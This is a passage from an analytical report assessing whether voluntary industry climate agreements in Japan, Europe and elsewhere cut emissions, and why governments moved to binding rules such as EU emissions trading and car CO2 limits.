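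The dates are a bigger problem. The comparison starts in 1990, seven years before Keidanren's plan, and ends in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident. The technique effect in manufacturing raised emissions until 2000, most of all between 1990 and 1995, and reduced them afterwards. The total of +50 million tonnes therefore includes reductions that began soon after the plan did. This timing fits the view that the plan worked, but it doesn't show that the plan was the cause. Lu and colleagues did not separate the plan's effect from that of energy prices or other sources of innovation. They argue that fuel prices would have affected every sector in much the same way, but even a uniform price effect would be counted in the technique effect, and a reader could mistake it for an effect of the plan.

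They also report that, among sectors with energy-intensity targets, only aluminium lowered its emissions per unit of output. The figures in their own table give reason to doubt this, because they include a technique effect of a 3.3 million tonne cut for petroleum refining, which also had an energy-intensity target, according to Komiyama. A weak link between energy-intensity targets and carbon dioxide emissions would not be surprising, since these targets don't count whether a firm switches to cleaner fuel or its electricity supplier burns more coal.

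Finally, Lu and colleagues tested whether the plan worked better in industries with a few large firms. They measured concentration by the combined market share of each sector's four biggest companies and found that more concentrated sectors tended to have larger cuts from technique. This makes sense because when an industry has only a few firms, the public can see who is lagging, and each firm's effort makes a visible difference to the total. Large firms can also better afford new equipment.

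The statistical link is weak, however. Concentration explains 12% of the variation between sectors, and the t-statistic of 1.84 is not significant at the usual 5% level. Steel's cut was more than ten times as large as any other sector's, so if the comparison was in tonnes, steel may account for much of the pattern. Two pairs of sectors also have identical figures, because the data did not separate limestone from other quarrying or machine tools from other industrial equipment. Concentrated industries may also have already been improving faster before 1997. Lu and colleagues conclude that the plan was ineffective in sectors with low concentration, but this correlation is not enough to support that conclusion.

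### A baseline fixed at 1997

The most detailed favourable evaluation came from RITE, a Japanese climate technology research institute where Akimoto and colleagues work. RITE's president chaired the committee that officially reviewed the plan, Akimoto attended as an observer, and Keidanren's secretariat joined the discussions.

Akimoto and colleagues calculated a baseline by multiplying each industry's actual production by its 1997 energy use or emissions per unit. This corrects for booms and slumps in output, which makes it better than a simple comparison with 1990. The steel industry used 16% less energy than this baseline, against a target of 15%. Carmakers emitted 28% less, against a target of 16%. Machine-tool builders used 11% more energy, although they had promised to use less. The cement makers' target was equal to the baseline, so they had promised no improvement on 1997.

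The four electrical and electronics associations had promised to cut emissions per unit by 17%. They cut them by 14%, and reached 24% only after counting emission credits they had bought. Komiyama reports an average reduction of 17% from the 1997 level across Keidanren's 34 industrial and energy sectors, against an average target of 10%.

The method is weak because it assumes that without the plan, industry would have stopped improving in 1997, so any improvement that would have happened anyway counts as the plan's achievement. We can easily calculate the effect of this assumption if we take 2010 as the middle of the target period.

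| Improvement per year without the plan | Business-as-usual level in 2010 (1997 = 1.00) | Reduction left for the plan to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None (the RITE baseline) | 1.00 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.94 | 11% |
| 1.0% | 0.88 | 5% |
| 1.4% | 0.83 | 0% |

The plan's apparent effect would be only 5% if business as usual meant meeting the energy conservation act's goal of a 1% improvement a year. It could be zero if business as usual followed the longer historical trend. Komiyama states that Japan's energy efficiency improved by 33% between 1973 and 1997, or 1.2% to 1.7% a year depending on how one reads the percentage. The plan's apparent effect disappears at around that rate. But these figures cover the whole economy and, as in Germany, include the oil shocks.

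RITE's assumption fits more recent history better. *Analysis on Emission Reduction Efforts of GHG Emissions in Japan* (Tokushige, Akimoto and colleagues, 2015) found that Japan's energy use per unit of GDP improved little after 1990 compared with that of many other rich countries. Lu and colleagues likewise found no gain from technique in manufacturing in the 1990s. If industry had stopped improving its energy efficiency by 1997, a flat baseline would be reasonable. The plan's effect could even exceed 17%, because a slump in orders can raise energy use per unit. Still, a plausible estimate falls within the table's range, probably nearer 5% than 17%, because the law already pushed factories in the same direction.

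Akimoto and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the voluntary plan cut emissions below business as usual. They acknowledge large uncertainties in any baseline and say that a proper one would need detailed cost data for each industry and company. They use this difficulty as an argument for voluntary plans, since a government cannot easily set fair limits for each firm without a baseline. But without a proper baseline, they also cannot show that the voluntary plan worked.

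Keidanren's next plan set targets relative to the disputed estimate of business-as-usual emissions. Steelmakers, for example, promised to emit 9 million tonnes less in 2030 than that estimate. Such a target adjusts to changes in production, but its value depends on how the industry calculates business as usual.

### The recession objection

Japan's target period, 2008 to 2012, included a global financial crisis and the earthquake of March 2011. Associations with absolute targets may therefore have met them because factories were idle.

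Akimoto and colleagues tested this with 14 associations that had met targets for total energy use or emissions. They estimated what production would have been if it had continued its average 1990–2006 growth rate. They adjusted energy use per unit for the higher output, using the past relationship between the two, and held the carbon content of electricity constant to remove the effect of the earthquake. Under these assumptions, 12 of the 14 associations would still have met their targets.

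This answers the narrow objection well, but the two exceptions, industrial machinery and steel, matter because steel produced roughly two fifths of the 34 industries' emissions. Steel emitted about 190 million tonnes in 2010, according to later figures from Keidanren, and all 34 industries together emitted 443 million tonnes, as Japan for Sustainability reported. The steel industry had promised to cut its total energy use to 10% below the 1990 level. It reached 10.7% below, but without the slump it would have reached only 7%.

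The method also treats a long decline as normal. Textile finishers had promised to cut their total to less than half the 1990 level, and they easily met that target both in reality and in RITE's estimate. The industry was probably already shrinking before 2006. If so, the estimate just continues that decline, and Kiko Network's complaint that associations with falling production chose absolute targets would still apply.

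Later results show how much a fall in production can contribute to emissions cuts. Emissions from the 31 industries in Keidanren's industrial sector fell by 24.3% between fiscal 2005 and 2020. Keidanren attributes 22.9 percentage points of this to lower economic activity, caused partly by the pandemic. Steelmaking emissions fell by 22.6% because output dropped by 26%, even though emissions per unit of output rose by about 5%. Most of that period falls after the plan of 1997 to 2012, so we can't tell from these figures whether the earlier cuts were genuine, but they do show that a federation can report a large cut while its factories become slightly less efficient.

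Akimoto and colleagues also looked for signs of effort that did not depend on a baseline. For each association, they measured how closely yearly changes in energy use per unit followed changes in production. If efficiency improves only when factories are busy, the improvement probably took little effort, but if it improves regardless of demand, the firms may have made an effort. RITE's chart marks each of these interpretations with an exclamation mark and a question mark. The method can help detect effort, but it can't identify the reason for it, which could be energy costs or a new law.

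Their cost estimates have a similar limitation. A computer model of the world's energy system put the cost of cutting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2010 at $57 in Japan, compared with $38 in Germany (the highest figure in the European Union), $17 in Britain and $3 in the United States. This suggests that Japan had already used up its cheap options, but that was the result of all its policies and decades of high energy prices. The steel industry offers two more specific examples. Companies replaced steam-driven power units with more efficient ones at about 2,700 yen per tonne of carbon dioxide saved, and fed waste plastic into coke ovens at about 13,000 yen per tonne. Firms would not normally accept such costs without something in return, but after 2005 they tended to avoid investing in the plastic method.

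### Did the plans make individual firms act?

Some of the plan's defenders think that looking for costly sacrifices misses its purpose. Sugiyama and Wakabayashi (2015), in *Role of VA in Japanese policy package*, argue that the Japanese plan helped firms find savings that were already worth making, whereas European agreements work like a hidden carbon price and therefore need penalties. Associations shared good practice and let members compare their energy use. Department stores, for instance, could see how they ranked against others of a similar size. Sugiyama and Wakabayashi, who work at the electric power industry's research institute, concede that the plan's effect is hard to separate from those of energy taxes and the energy conservation act.

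Their argument is compatible with the economists' test. A saving that pays for itself still counts as an effect of the plan if the firm would otherwise have overlooked it. Böhringer and Frondel accept this and regard such overlooked savings as the main way a voluntary commitment could work, but they doubt that a federation's promise would prompt many firms to look for them.

Wakabayashi (2013), in *Voluntary business activities to mitigate climate change*, is more positive. She studied three Japanese cases using interviews with business organisations, documents and data, and concluded that voluntary action had been more effective for the environment than the alternatives, provided that capable associations and government encouragement supported it. But she chose cases in which voluntary action had played a successful role, and her interviewees had an interest in keeping it voluntary. Her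 study is therefore more useful for understanding how a plan can work than for estimating the share of plans that work.

Wakabayashi and Arimura (2016), in *Voluntary agreements to encourage proactive firm action against climate change*, used a broader sample. They surveyed 2,016 firms and received 1,058 replies, 764 of them usable. Only 83 of those 764 firms had set their own emissions target before their association adopted a plan. Of 668 that had not, 412 set one afterwards and 241 still had none by 2012.

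Many of those firms might have set a target anyway as concern about the climate grew. To allow for this, Wakabayashi and Arimura studied how long firms took to set their first target, using a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. After accounting for a firm's size and whether the energy conservation act covered it, they estimated that a firm without a target was about 2.2 times as likely to set one in any given year if its association had a plan. The act had an effect of about the same size.

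The plans had more effect on smaller firms. A plan made firms with fewer than 300 employees almost four times as likely to set a target in a given year, and firms with 300 to 3,000 employees about twice as likely. For firms with more than 3,000 employees, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without an association plan, these firms were already about nine times as likely as the smallest firms to set a target.

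This is the best evidence that Keidanren's approach changed what some firms did, because it compares firms with and without a plan instead of relying on a trend. But the average association plan dates from 1998, just after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, so part of the effect may come from the attention climate policy received then. Wakabayashi and Arimura also tested a separate measure of peer pressure and found no statistically clear effect, although Akimoto and colleagues credit peer pressure with part of the plan's success.

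The study's findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who thought the plan worked best in industries dominated by a few large firms, because the two studies measured different things. Wakabayashi and Arimura measured whether a firm had a target, while Lu and colleagues measured emissions per unit of output. A small firm may set a target without cutting its emissions much, and a large firm may cut a great deal under a target it would have set anyway. In heavy industries such as steel and electricity, large firms produce most of the emissions, so a plan that mainly persuades small firms to set targets could change the behaviour of hundreds of companies and still have little effect on the national total.

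## Which voluntary programmes did better, and why?

Some governments combined voluntary pledges with incentives such as a tax rebate, a threat of regulation or public recognition. Morgenstern and Pizer edited a book of case studies of such programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarised the results in *Resources*. The estimated effects ranged from 0 to 28%. For the energy and climate programmes, they were always below 10% and typically closer to 5%, which Morgenstern and Pizer think is about the most such programmes can achieve.

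Stronger incentives made only a small difference to how much each participant cut. Effects were smallest under the German declaration and Climate Wise, an American programme, which had the weakest incentives, and largest, though still below 10%, under the British and Danish agreements and Keidanren's plan, which had the strongest. Incentives mattered more for how many firms joined. If participants produce a tenth of an industry's emissions and cut them by 5%, the industry's total falls by only 0.5%. The British agreements covered about 12,000 sites, nearly all that were eligible, and these produced almost 44% of the country's industrial emissions. The same 5% cut there would lower the industrial total by about 2.2%.

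### Toxic chemicals and chip-making gases

The 28% comes from the only non-energy programme in the set, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme. Launched in 1991, it asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell by well over 50%, but that includes cuts made in the three years before the programme began. Some of the cuts were also compulsory under the Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Several studies still credited the programme with part of the fall. A later study left out two chemicals covered by the treaty and found that joining led to higher releases, so the 28% is doubtful.

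Even so, there are good reasons to expect more from a programme on toxic chemicals. Morgenstern and Pizer point out that toxic releases can harm people living near the factory, whereas the damage from carbon dioxide is global. A factory can also often capture a toxic chemical before it leaves the chimney. Firms had no practical way to do this with carbon dioxide from fuel, so they had to use less energy, which their energy bills already gave them a reason to do.

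The semiconductor industry's plan for perfluorocarbons fits this explanation. Chip makers use these gases to etch circuits and clean equipment, and a tonne of them traps thousands of times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a group of chip industry associations from the main producing countries, promised to cut total emissions to at least 10% below their 1995 level by 2010 (some countries used a slightly later base year). It later reported a cut of about 32%.

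This is an absolute target in a fast-growing industry, so meeting it is much harder to dismiss than meeting a target because factories were idle. If output had only doubled and emissions per chip had stayed the same, business as usual would have been 200% of the 1995 level, and a result of 68% would be a cut of about two thirds. But that baseline assumes no improvement without the plan, the same weakness as in the favourable Japanese evaluation. Chip makers also had commercial reasons to change, because newer cleaning methods wasted less gas and put expensive machines back to work sooner. The plan clearly beat its target and probably beat business as usual, though we can't tell by how much from the council's figure. Its success is also hard to copy in steel or cement, where the emissions come from the fuel and raw materials.

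### What a threat is worth

A firm may accept a costly voluntary target because it expects something worse if it refuses. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this idea formally in 1998. According to *Effectiveness energy covenants* (Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues, 2010), their model implies that voluntary agreements can work if the regulator can credibly threaten a tax or a standard.

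Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. If the firm does nothing, its expected cost is 30 (0.30 × 100). A firm that cares only about expected cost will therefore spend up to 30 on voluntary measures if that removes the threat of the law.

The government can gain from the deal too. Suppose the law would cut emissions by 100 tonnes at a cost of 1 per tonne, but a firm free to choose its own methods can cut them for 0.80 per tonne. With a budget of 30, the firm can cut 37.5 tonnes, whereas waiting for the law gets the government 30 tonnes on average. Any agreement between 30 and 37.5 tonnes leaves both sides better off, and their bargaining power determines the exact figure.

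The most the firm will accept depends on how likely the law is to pass. If an election lowers that chance to 10%, the firm's limit falls from 30 to 10, and if its promise isn't binding, it may stop halfway through carrying it out.

Free riding can undo such a bargain in a federation. Suppose ten equal firms each pay 3 to remove a 30% risk of a law that would cost each of them 10. If one firm does nothing, the risk rises from zero to, say, 5%, an expected cost to that firm of 0.5. Because it saves 3, it is better off doing nothing, and the other nine firms have the same incentive.

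Economists disagree about how much the threat of legislation can improve voluntary agreements. Matthieu Glachant's 2007 model, which Dijkgraaf and colleagues summarise, implies that a government with a credible threat would do better to carry it out, and that voluntary agreements are useful mainly where lobbying has made legislation impossible. Bailey is more optimistic in *'Voluntary' environmental agreements and climate policy*, arguing that negotiated agreements can be the main cause of emission cuts when backed by the threat of a tax or trading scheme.

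Bailey's own cases show how easily industry can bargain the threat away. The BDI had been negotiating with the German government since 1990 but refused to sign until the government dropped its discussions of a national carbon tax. That left the threat of a rule on waste heat, which would have cost industry less. In Australia there was hardly any threat. The federal government ran the Greenhouse Challenge programme from 1995, and in 2004 it ruled out emissions trading for the near future. When it relaunched the programme in 2005, only the top tier of members had to set numerical targets, and they faced no penalty for missing them. About 25 of some 780 members were due for outside verification in 2006. Critics, including an Australian Senate committee, said the programme gave firms no reason to go beyond business as usual.

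### Tax rebates in Denmark

Denmark used an actual tax, rather than the threat of a law, to get firms to sign agreements. From 1996, an energy-intensive company could get back almost all of its carbon tax if it signed an agreement with the Danish Energy Agency. If it broke the agreement, it had to repay the whole rebate. This largely solves the free-rider problem, because a company that does nothing pays the full tax.

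The agreements also avoided haggling over a percentage. Under the later version of the scheme, which Vejen and Petersen describe in *25 years of experiences with the voluntary agreement scheme for large industries*, a company first sets up a certified energy management system and searches its plant for possible savings. It then has a year to carry out every project that would pay for itself within five years. It repeats the search annually, and an outside certifier and a technical expert check the resulting plan. The company must also investigate harder areas that an ordinary energy audit would miss. The agency put more emphasis on production processes after early evaluations found that companies had looked mostly at boilers and compressed air, which use little of the energy in heavy industry.

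The company calculates the payback time using the energy price with the tax it would owe if it had no agreement, which restores some of the incentive to save energy that the rebate removed. Suppose a heat exchanger costs €100,000 and saves energy worth €18,000 a year at the price the company pays, or €22,000 at the fully taxed price. It would take 5.6 years to pay for itself at the lower price, and the company could refuse to install it, but it takes only 4.5 years at the taxed price, so the company has to install it.

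The evidence suggests a modest effect. The analyses that Morgenstern and Pizer cite found reductions of 2 to 8%, though they distrust the upper figure because it comes from a study with few firms. In 2002 Thomas Bjørner and Henrik Jensen compared 3,762 Danish companies, only 60 of which had agreements. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, they found that agreements cut energy use by 9% between 1993 and 1997, or 6% after allowing for the lower tax that participants paid. With only 60 participants, a few unusual companies could shift the result. Companies that already expected to use less energy also had more reason to sign, and Bjørner and Jensen did not correct for this.

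The official figures are in the same range. Vejen and Petersen report average savings of 5% per agreement period of up to three years, though Vejen works for the agency that runs the scheme. In 1999 the Danish government estimated that its whole package of taxes, subsidies and agreements would save 2.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's *Green Tax Package 1995*. Taxes accounted for half of that, which leaves at most 1.15 million tonnes for subsidies and agreements together. *Green Tax Package 1995* gives the total as 3.8% of industry's emissions, but that would put industry's emissions at about 60 million tonnes, which is closer to Denmark's national total.

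The scheme depended on the tax. When Denmark cut its fuel taxes for industry to the European minimum in 2010, the agreements shrank to cover only electricity, which the country still taxed.

### Long-term agreements in the Netherlands

From 1992, long-term agreements with industry were the Dutch government's main policy for saving energy. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement?* estimates their effect in two ways. One method estimates how much energy firms saved by changing their investment decisions. The other compares the recorded improvement in efficiency with a business-as-usual model. The study concludes that the agreements caused between a quarter and a half of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing, so at least half would have happened anyway.

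That share is easier to compare with other programmes as a percentage of energy use. In a later agreement, published by the Dutch enterprise agency (RVO, 2008), the government and industry say that efficiency had improved by an average of 2% a year over 15 years. If a quarter to a half of this was due to the agreements, efficiency would have improved by 1 to 1.5% a year without them. After ten years, energy use per unit of output would be 5 to 10% below business as usual. The calculation is rough because the two sources cover different periods and the 2% is the parties' own figure, but the result is close to the Danish one. The high estimate is twice the low one, which is a fair measure of how uncertain the baseline is.

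### What the British comparison shows

Britain offered firms a similar deal with looser obligations. In April 2001 it introduced the Climate Change Levy, an energy tax that added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. In certain industries, a firm could avoid 80% of the tax on a plant by joining a Climate Change Agreement and accepting a target for the plant's energy use or carbon emissions. On an annual energy bill of £1 million, the tax would be about £150,000 without an agreement and £30,000 with one. By the bargaining logic above, the firm should have been willing to accept a target that cost up to £120,000 a year.

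The government seems to have asked for far less, judging by the evidence in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014). On average, the targets required an 11% improvement in energy efficiency between 2000 and 2010. Officials compared this with a business-as-usual forecast of 4.8%, but the European Commission forecast 9.5%, and the British trade department forecast 11.5% with the tax included. By 2002 the industries were already reporting annual savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon, compared with a target of 2.5 million for 2010, partly because steel production had collapsed.

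The rules also made it easier for plants to keep their tax discount. More than two thirds of industries chose a base year before 2000, so they could count improvements made before the agreements. A plant that missed its target kept its discount if its industry as a whole succeeded, and in 2004 about 250 sites or groups of sites benefited from this. Others could buy emission permits, which mostly cost £7 to £15 per tonne of carbon, compared with £16 to £31 for the full tax on the main fuels. Officials didn't know each firm's costs, and they may not have wanted to press industries that faced foreign competition.

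Martin and colleagues then compared plants in agreements with plants that paid the full tax. A direct comparison would be misleading, because large, energy-intensive plants were the most likely to join, so the researchers made use of the eligibility rules. Only plants with certain kinds of regulated pollution could join, however much energy they used. For example, a factory that made glass containers was eligible, but one that recycled them was not. The researchers used eligibility to predict which plants would pay the full tax, and tested whether those plants' energy use changed differently after 2001. In the year before the tax, the two groups had followed similar trends.

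Plants that paid the full tax cut their electricity use by about 20% (22.6 log points) relative to plants in agreements. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 36%, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. For carbon dioxide, the estimated difference was 8.4% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Martin and colleagues found no significant effect on jobs or plant closures, although fear of those effects was the reason for the discount.

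The agreements may still have reduced electricity use, because the comparison includes no plants that faced neither policy. Suppose a full-tax plant uses 80 units of electricity and a similar plant in an agreement uses 100. If both would have used 100 without any policy, the agreement had no effect and the tax cut use by 20%. If both would have used 110, the agreement cut use by 9% and the tax by 27%. The gap between the plants is 20 units in both cases. Martin and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the tax's effect as additional to whatever the agreements achieved.

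Studies disagree about the effect of the agreements themselves. An economic modelling study for the government concluded that industry would have met the targets without the agreements. Paul Ekins and Ben Etheridge argued in 2006 that the package had saved more carbon than the full tax alone would have, because managers who had to measure their energy use discovered cheap ways to save it. But their argument relies on official savings figures that depend on the low 4.8% forecast. The weak targets and the lack of pressure to meet them make a large effect unlikely.

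The agreements replaced most of a tax that worked, and this finding matters more for policy. Martin and colleagues calculate that if every plant had paid the full rate, electricity use in manufacturing would have been at least 13.4% lower. An agreement can therefore lower emissions compared with business as usual and still leave them higher than they would have been under the policy it replaced.

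An international comparison also favours taxes. Dijkgraaf and colleagues collected 78 voluntary agreements in 24 rich countries between 1978 and 2006, and tested whether countries used less energy or emitted less carbon dioxide relative to the size of their economies when they had more agreements. They found no clear effect, even for the 17 strictest agreements. Higher energy prices, including taxes, were consistently associated with lower energy use. Across all their tests, taxes had a significant effect in the expected direction in 535 of 828 cases (65%), compared with 92 of 2,246 (4%) for agreements.

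They say that 92 is fewer than chance alone would produce, but this seems to be a mistake. At the 5% level, chance would give about 112 significant results, but only about 56 would be in the expected direction, and their count includes only those. The excess over 56 is too small to be good evidence that the agreements worked, especially as many of the tests overlap. A better defence of the agreements is that the method is crude, because it mostly counts agreements, whatever share of a country's energy use they cover. For industry, the estimated first-year effect of one more agreement had a margin of error of about 1.5% in either direction, so the study could easily miss a modest effect like Denmark's.

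### Early and late joiners

A programme's average result can also hide differences between its members. Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry. The industry's main trade association helped create it to show that regulation was unnecessary. Each company chose its own commitment, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time.

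Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large electricity companies, of which 62 joined at the opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. They first estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or not at all, using features such as its size and the political pressure it faced. They then tested whether those probabilities predicted the company's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Participants as a whole did no better than outsiders. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than outsiders, while late joiners' emissions were slightly, but not significantly, higher.

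The two groups joined for different reasons. Early joiners tended to be prominent companies in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they had already invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less than even the companies that stayed out. By the time most of them signed, membership had become an easy way to avoid criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

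The estimated effect for early joiners is too large to be credible. Delmas and Montes-Sancho calculate that an average company that joined early would go from 0.69 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. They describe this 70% cut as a 14.1% decrease, apparently by dividing it by five years. To achieve the full cut, a company that burned mostly coal would have had to replace nearly all its power stations in four years. The implausible number may come from their method, which compares levels of emissions during the programme rather than changes since before it began, so companies that were already cleaner could look as if the programme had improved them. It is safer to conclude that early joiners performed better than late joiners, and that the programme may have had little to do with it.

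### Pledges in a laboratory

An experiment avoids the baseline problem because the researcher can assign people at random and observe a group without a pledge. For *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore to play an online game in groups of three.

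In each round, every player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 points per unit. But production also raised the risk of a disaster, which would wipe out a player's earnings for that round:

risk of disaster = (total production of the group ÷ 100)²

If all three players look after only themselves, each produces 25.8 units, the risk is 60%, and average earnings are about 124 points. If they each hold back to 19.2 units, the risk falls to 33% and average earnings rise to about 154 points. But each player is tempted to produce a little more while the others hold back.

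After three ordinary rounds to measure business as usual, some groups could make pledges. Players proposed their own limits, the group voted on them, and each player then decided whether to join. In some groups, a player who exceeded a pledge lost 8 points per unit. In others, players rated one another after each round, and the best-rated player had a tree planted in their name.

| Rules | Average production | Players who joined | Pledges below business as usual | Pledges kept |
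|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Ratings only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

None of the rules reduced production. Players kept at least 90% of their pledges, but most of the pledges were easy to keep. With pledges alone, the average pledge was a limit of 25.4 units, above the 23.5 units that players produced without pledges. Penalties made players more likely to keep their pledges, but production did not fall because the limits they had chosen were undemanding. Players gave lower ratings to those who produced more, but a poor rating did not lead anyone to produce less afterwards.

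The students were playing for about 11 Singapore dollars, and half an hour is too short for reputation to matter much, so they may have behaved differently from steel companies. Still, the result matches what happened in the British agreements, where compliance reached 99% under targets that demanded little. But Del Ponte and colleagues tested only penalties that players could escape by pledging little or staying out. They calculate that the same penalty would bring production down to the best level for the group if everyone had to join and pledge to produce no more than 19.2 units. Denmark came closer to those conditions, because companies that stayed out paid the full tax and those that joined could not choose how little to do.

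## What led governments to replace voluntary plans with binding rules?

Binding rules followed missed targets in only one of the three main cases, the European car makers' agreement. German industry was ahead of its targets when the European Union imposed emissions trading, and the Japanese government had called Keidanren's plan a success eleven years before parliament made emissions trading compulsory.

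### Germany and the EU emissions trading system

In an emissions trading system, the government usually issues a limited number of allowances, and each firm must hand one over for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. A firm that can cut emissions cheaply can sell its spare allowances to one that can't. The European Commission opened the debate on such a system with a discussion paper in 2000. Germany was still extending its voluntary system while the Commission designed this compulsory one. In November 2000, the German government and industry signed the last version of their voluntary agreement, which a summary of German climate policy on European Sources Online describes as the "core tool" for industry. In June 2001, industry added a pledge to make more use of co-generation, the production of heat and electricity together.

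The pressure for binding rules came from the Kyoto Protocol. The voluntary record gave the Commission no obvious reason to step in, since most of the German associations had already met their individual commitments by 2000. But in a resolution on the proposed trading law, the German Bundestag (2002) noted that the EU had to cut its emissions by 8% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 and had achieved roughly 4% by 2000. Germany's share of the effort was a 21% cut. German industry could not bring the whole EU within its limit even by keeping every promise.

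Industry's main objection to compulsory emissions trading was that companies would face two policies for the same goal. At a meeting recorded in the European Energy Forum's *Trading of emission rights*, one speaker argued that an EU law must respect Germany's negotiated agreements and that double regulation would be open to legal challenge. A speaker from the chemical company BASF added that managing carbon dioxide at European level was inefficient because it was a global problem. Two German Christian Democrats in the European Parliament complained that compulsory trading would penalise a country that had already done a great deal, according to Agence Europe's *Karl Heinz Florenz and Werner Langen call for greater flexibility* (2002). The electricity industry was still pressing for a voluntary version a few weeks before ministers met in December 2002 to decide, according to Reuters' *Voluntary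 emissions directive best-Germany's VDEW*.

The German government partly agreed with them. Skjærseth and Wettestad, who studied how the EU made this law, write that Germany struggled to agree on a single position but firmly opposed compulsory participation in the first phase. The German Environment Ministry's *Federal Government reaches breakthrough in emissions trading* lists the concessions Germany received in return for giving way. Governments could exempt particular plants or whole industries from 2005 to 2007, which Germany had wanted for industries that had signed the voluntary agreement. They could also hand out allowances for free, and Germany planned to do so on the basis of the declaration. The ministry promised that trading would add no burden beyond what industry had already pledged.

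Watanabe (2005) examines why Germany accepted the EU emissions trading system, which clashed with its own voluntary declaration. She attributes this mainly to the EU's procedure for adopting environmental laws and to other governments' support for trading. The procedure required only a qualified majority of governments, so Germany could not block the law alone. The EU adopted the law in 2003, and trading began in 2005.

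The promise of no extra burden soon led to a dispute. When the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, published a draft allocation of allowances in early 2004, companies said it would force them to cut emissions by another 7.5% on top of their voluntary measures (DW, *Emissions Trading Plan Riles Industry*, 2004, and a related DW report). Martin Wansleben, head of the German chambers of commerce, called it a trick to base the binding plan on industry's voluntary offer. Firms that expect a government to turn their pledges into legal limits have a reason to pledge less.

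German industry later changed its mind about emissions trading. BDI, the federation that had led the voluntary declaration, promoted EU trading as "a leading instrument" in *Fit-for-55* (2021) and wanted a common carbon market with Europe's main trading partners. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, now want EU trading to remain the flagship of European climate policy. Industry still contests how strict the system should be. At a BDI conference in October 2025, BASF's chief executive warned that the planned tightening would leave companies "desperately looking" for allowances, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German industry urges debate about planned tightening EU emissions allowance allocations* (2025).

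### The car makers' 140 grams

In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised the Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean makers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The average had been 186 grams in 1995, so this meant a cut of about 25%. The Commission accepted the promise in place of a law but said it would legislate if the makers failed.

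In February 2007 the Commission reported that the average had fallen to 163 grams by 2004. The makers had cut 23 grams in nine years and had four years left to cut another 23, so they needed to go from about 2.6 grams a year to almost 6. The Commission concluded that voluntary action would not be enough to reach the EU's longer-term goal of 120 grams, and it announced a law without waiting for the 2008 deadline. The makers later missed their 140-gram target, with an average of about 154 grams in 2008.

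Carmakers argued that buyers wanted larger and safer cars, which are heavier, and that the whole cut should not have to come from engine technology. They asked for more time and for credit for other measures, such as better tyres and biofuels. Regulation 443/2009, passed in April 2009, gave them much of this. It required an average of 130 grams, left the remaining 10 to other measures, and applied fully only from 2015.

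The 1998 promise was a collective average, so no single company was responsible for missing it. The law gave each manufacturer its own limit, which depended on the weight of its cars:

limit in grams per km = 130 + 0.0457 × (average weight in kg − 1,372)

A company whose cars weighed 1,572 kilograms on average could therefore emit 139 grams, while one whose cars weighed 1,172 kilograms could emit only 121. This formula settled a dispute between German makers of heavy cars and the French and Italian makers of light ones. The law also set fines. Until 2018, a company 5 grams over its limit owed €235 for every car it sold, or €235 million for a million cars.

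New cars met the 130-gram average in 2013, two years early, which is a much better record than the voluntary agreement's. But that record overstates how well the law worked, because the figures come from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and emissions on the road widened over the same years.

### Japan's long route to a compulsory scheme

*Are Vested Interests Still “Vested”?* (Iwabuchi 2023), a University of Tokyo thesis, gives the fullest account of the Japanese debate. In 2005 the Japanese government adopted a plan for meeting its Kyoto emissions limit and made Keidanren's voluntary plan the main measure for industry. The government's plan included neither a carbon tax nor a compulsory emissions trading scheme because industry resisted them. Instead, the environment ministry started a small voluntary trading scheme that year, in which companies could receive equipment subsidies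 if they committed to cutting emissions.

In June 2008 the prime minister, Yasuo Fukuda, announced a larger trial. Steel and power companies disliked the idea but agreed to take part because Japan was about to host a G8 summit and wanted it to succeed. The trial began that October under Fukuda's successor, Taro Aso, and had no compulsory cap. Companies chose their own targets, set as either a total or a ratio. According to Arimura and colleagues, these targets had to be consistent with the Keidanren plan for the company's industry, if there was one. The trial therefore tested how to trade allowances but added little pressure to cut emissions. In Arimura and colleagues' survey of listed companies, 13.9% took part in the environment ministry's scheme and 5.6% in the larger trial, while more than 80% had not considered joining either.

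The next year the government had to choose a national target for 2020. Industry supported a cut of 4% from the 2005 level. Japan's emissions in 2005 were about 8% above 1990, so this target would have left them roughly 4% above 1990. Aso chose a 15% cut instead, equivalent to 8% below 1990.

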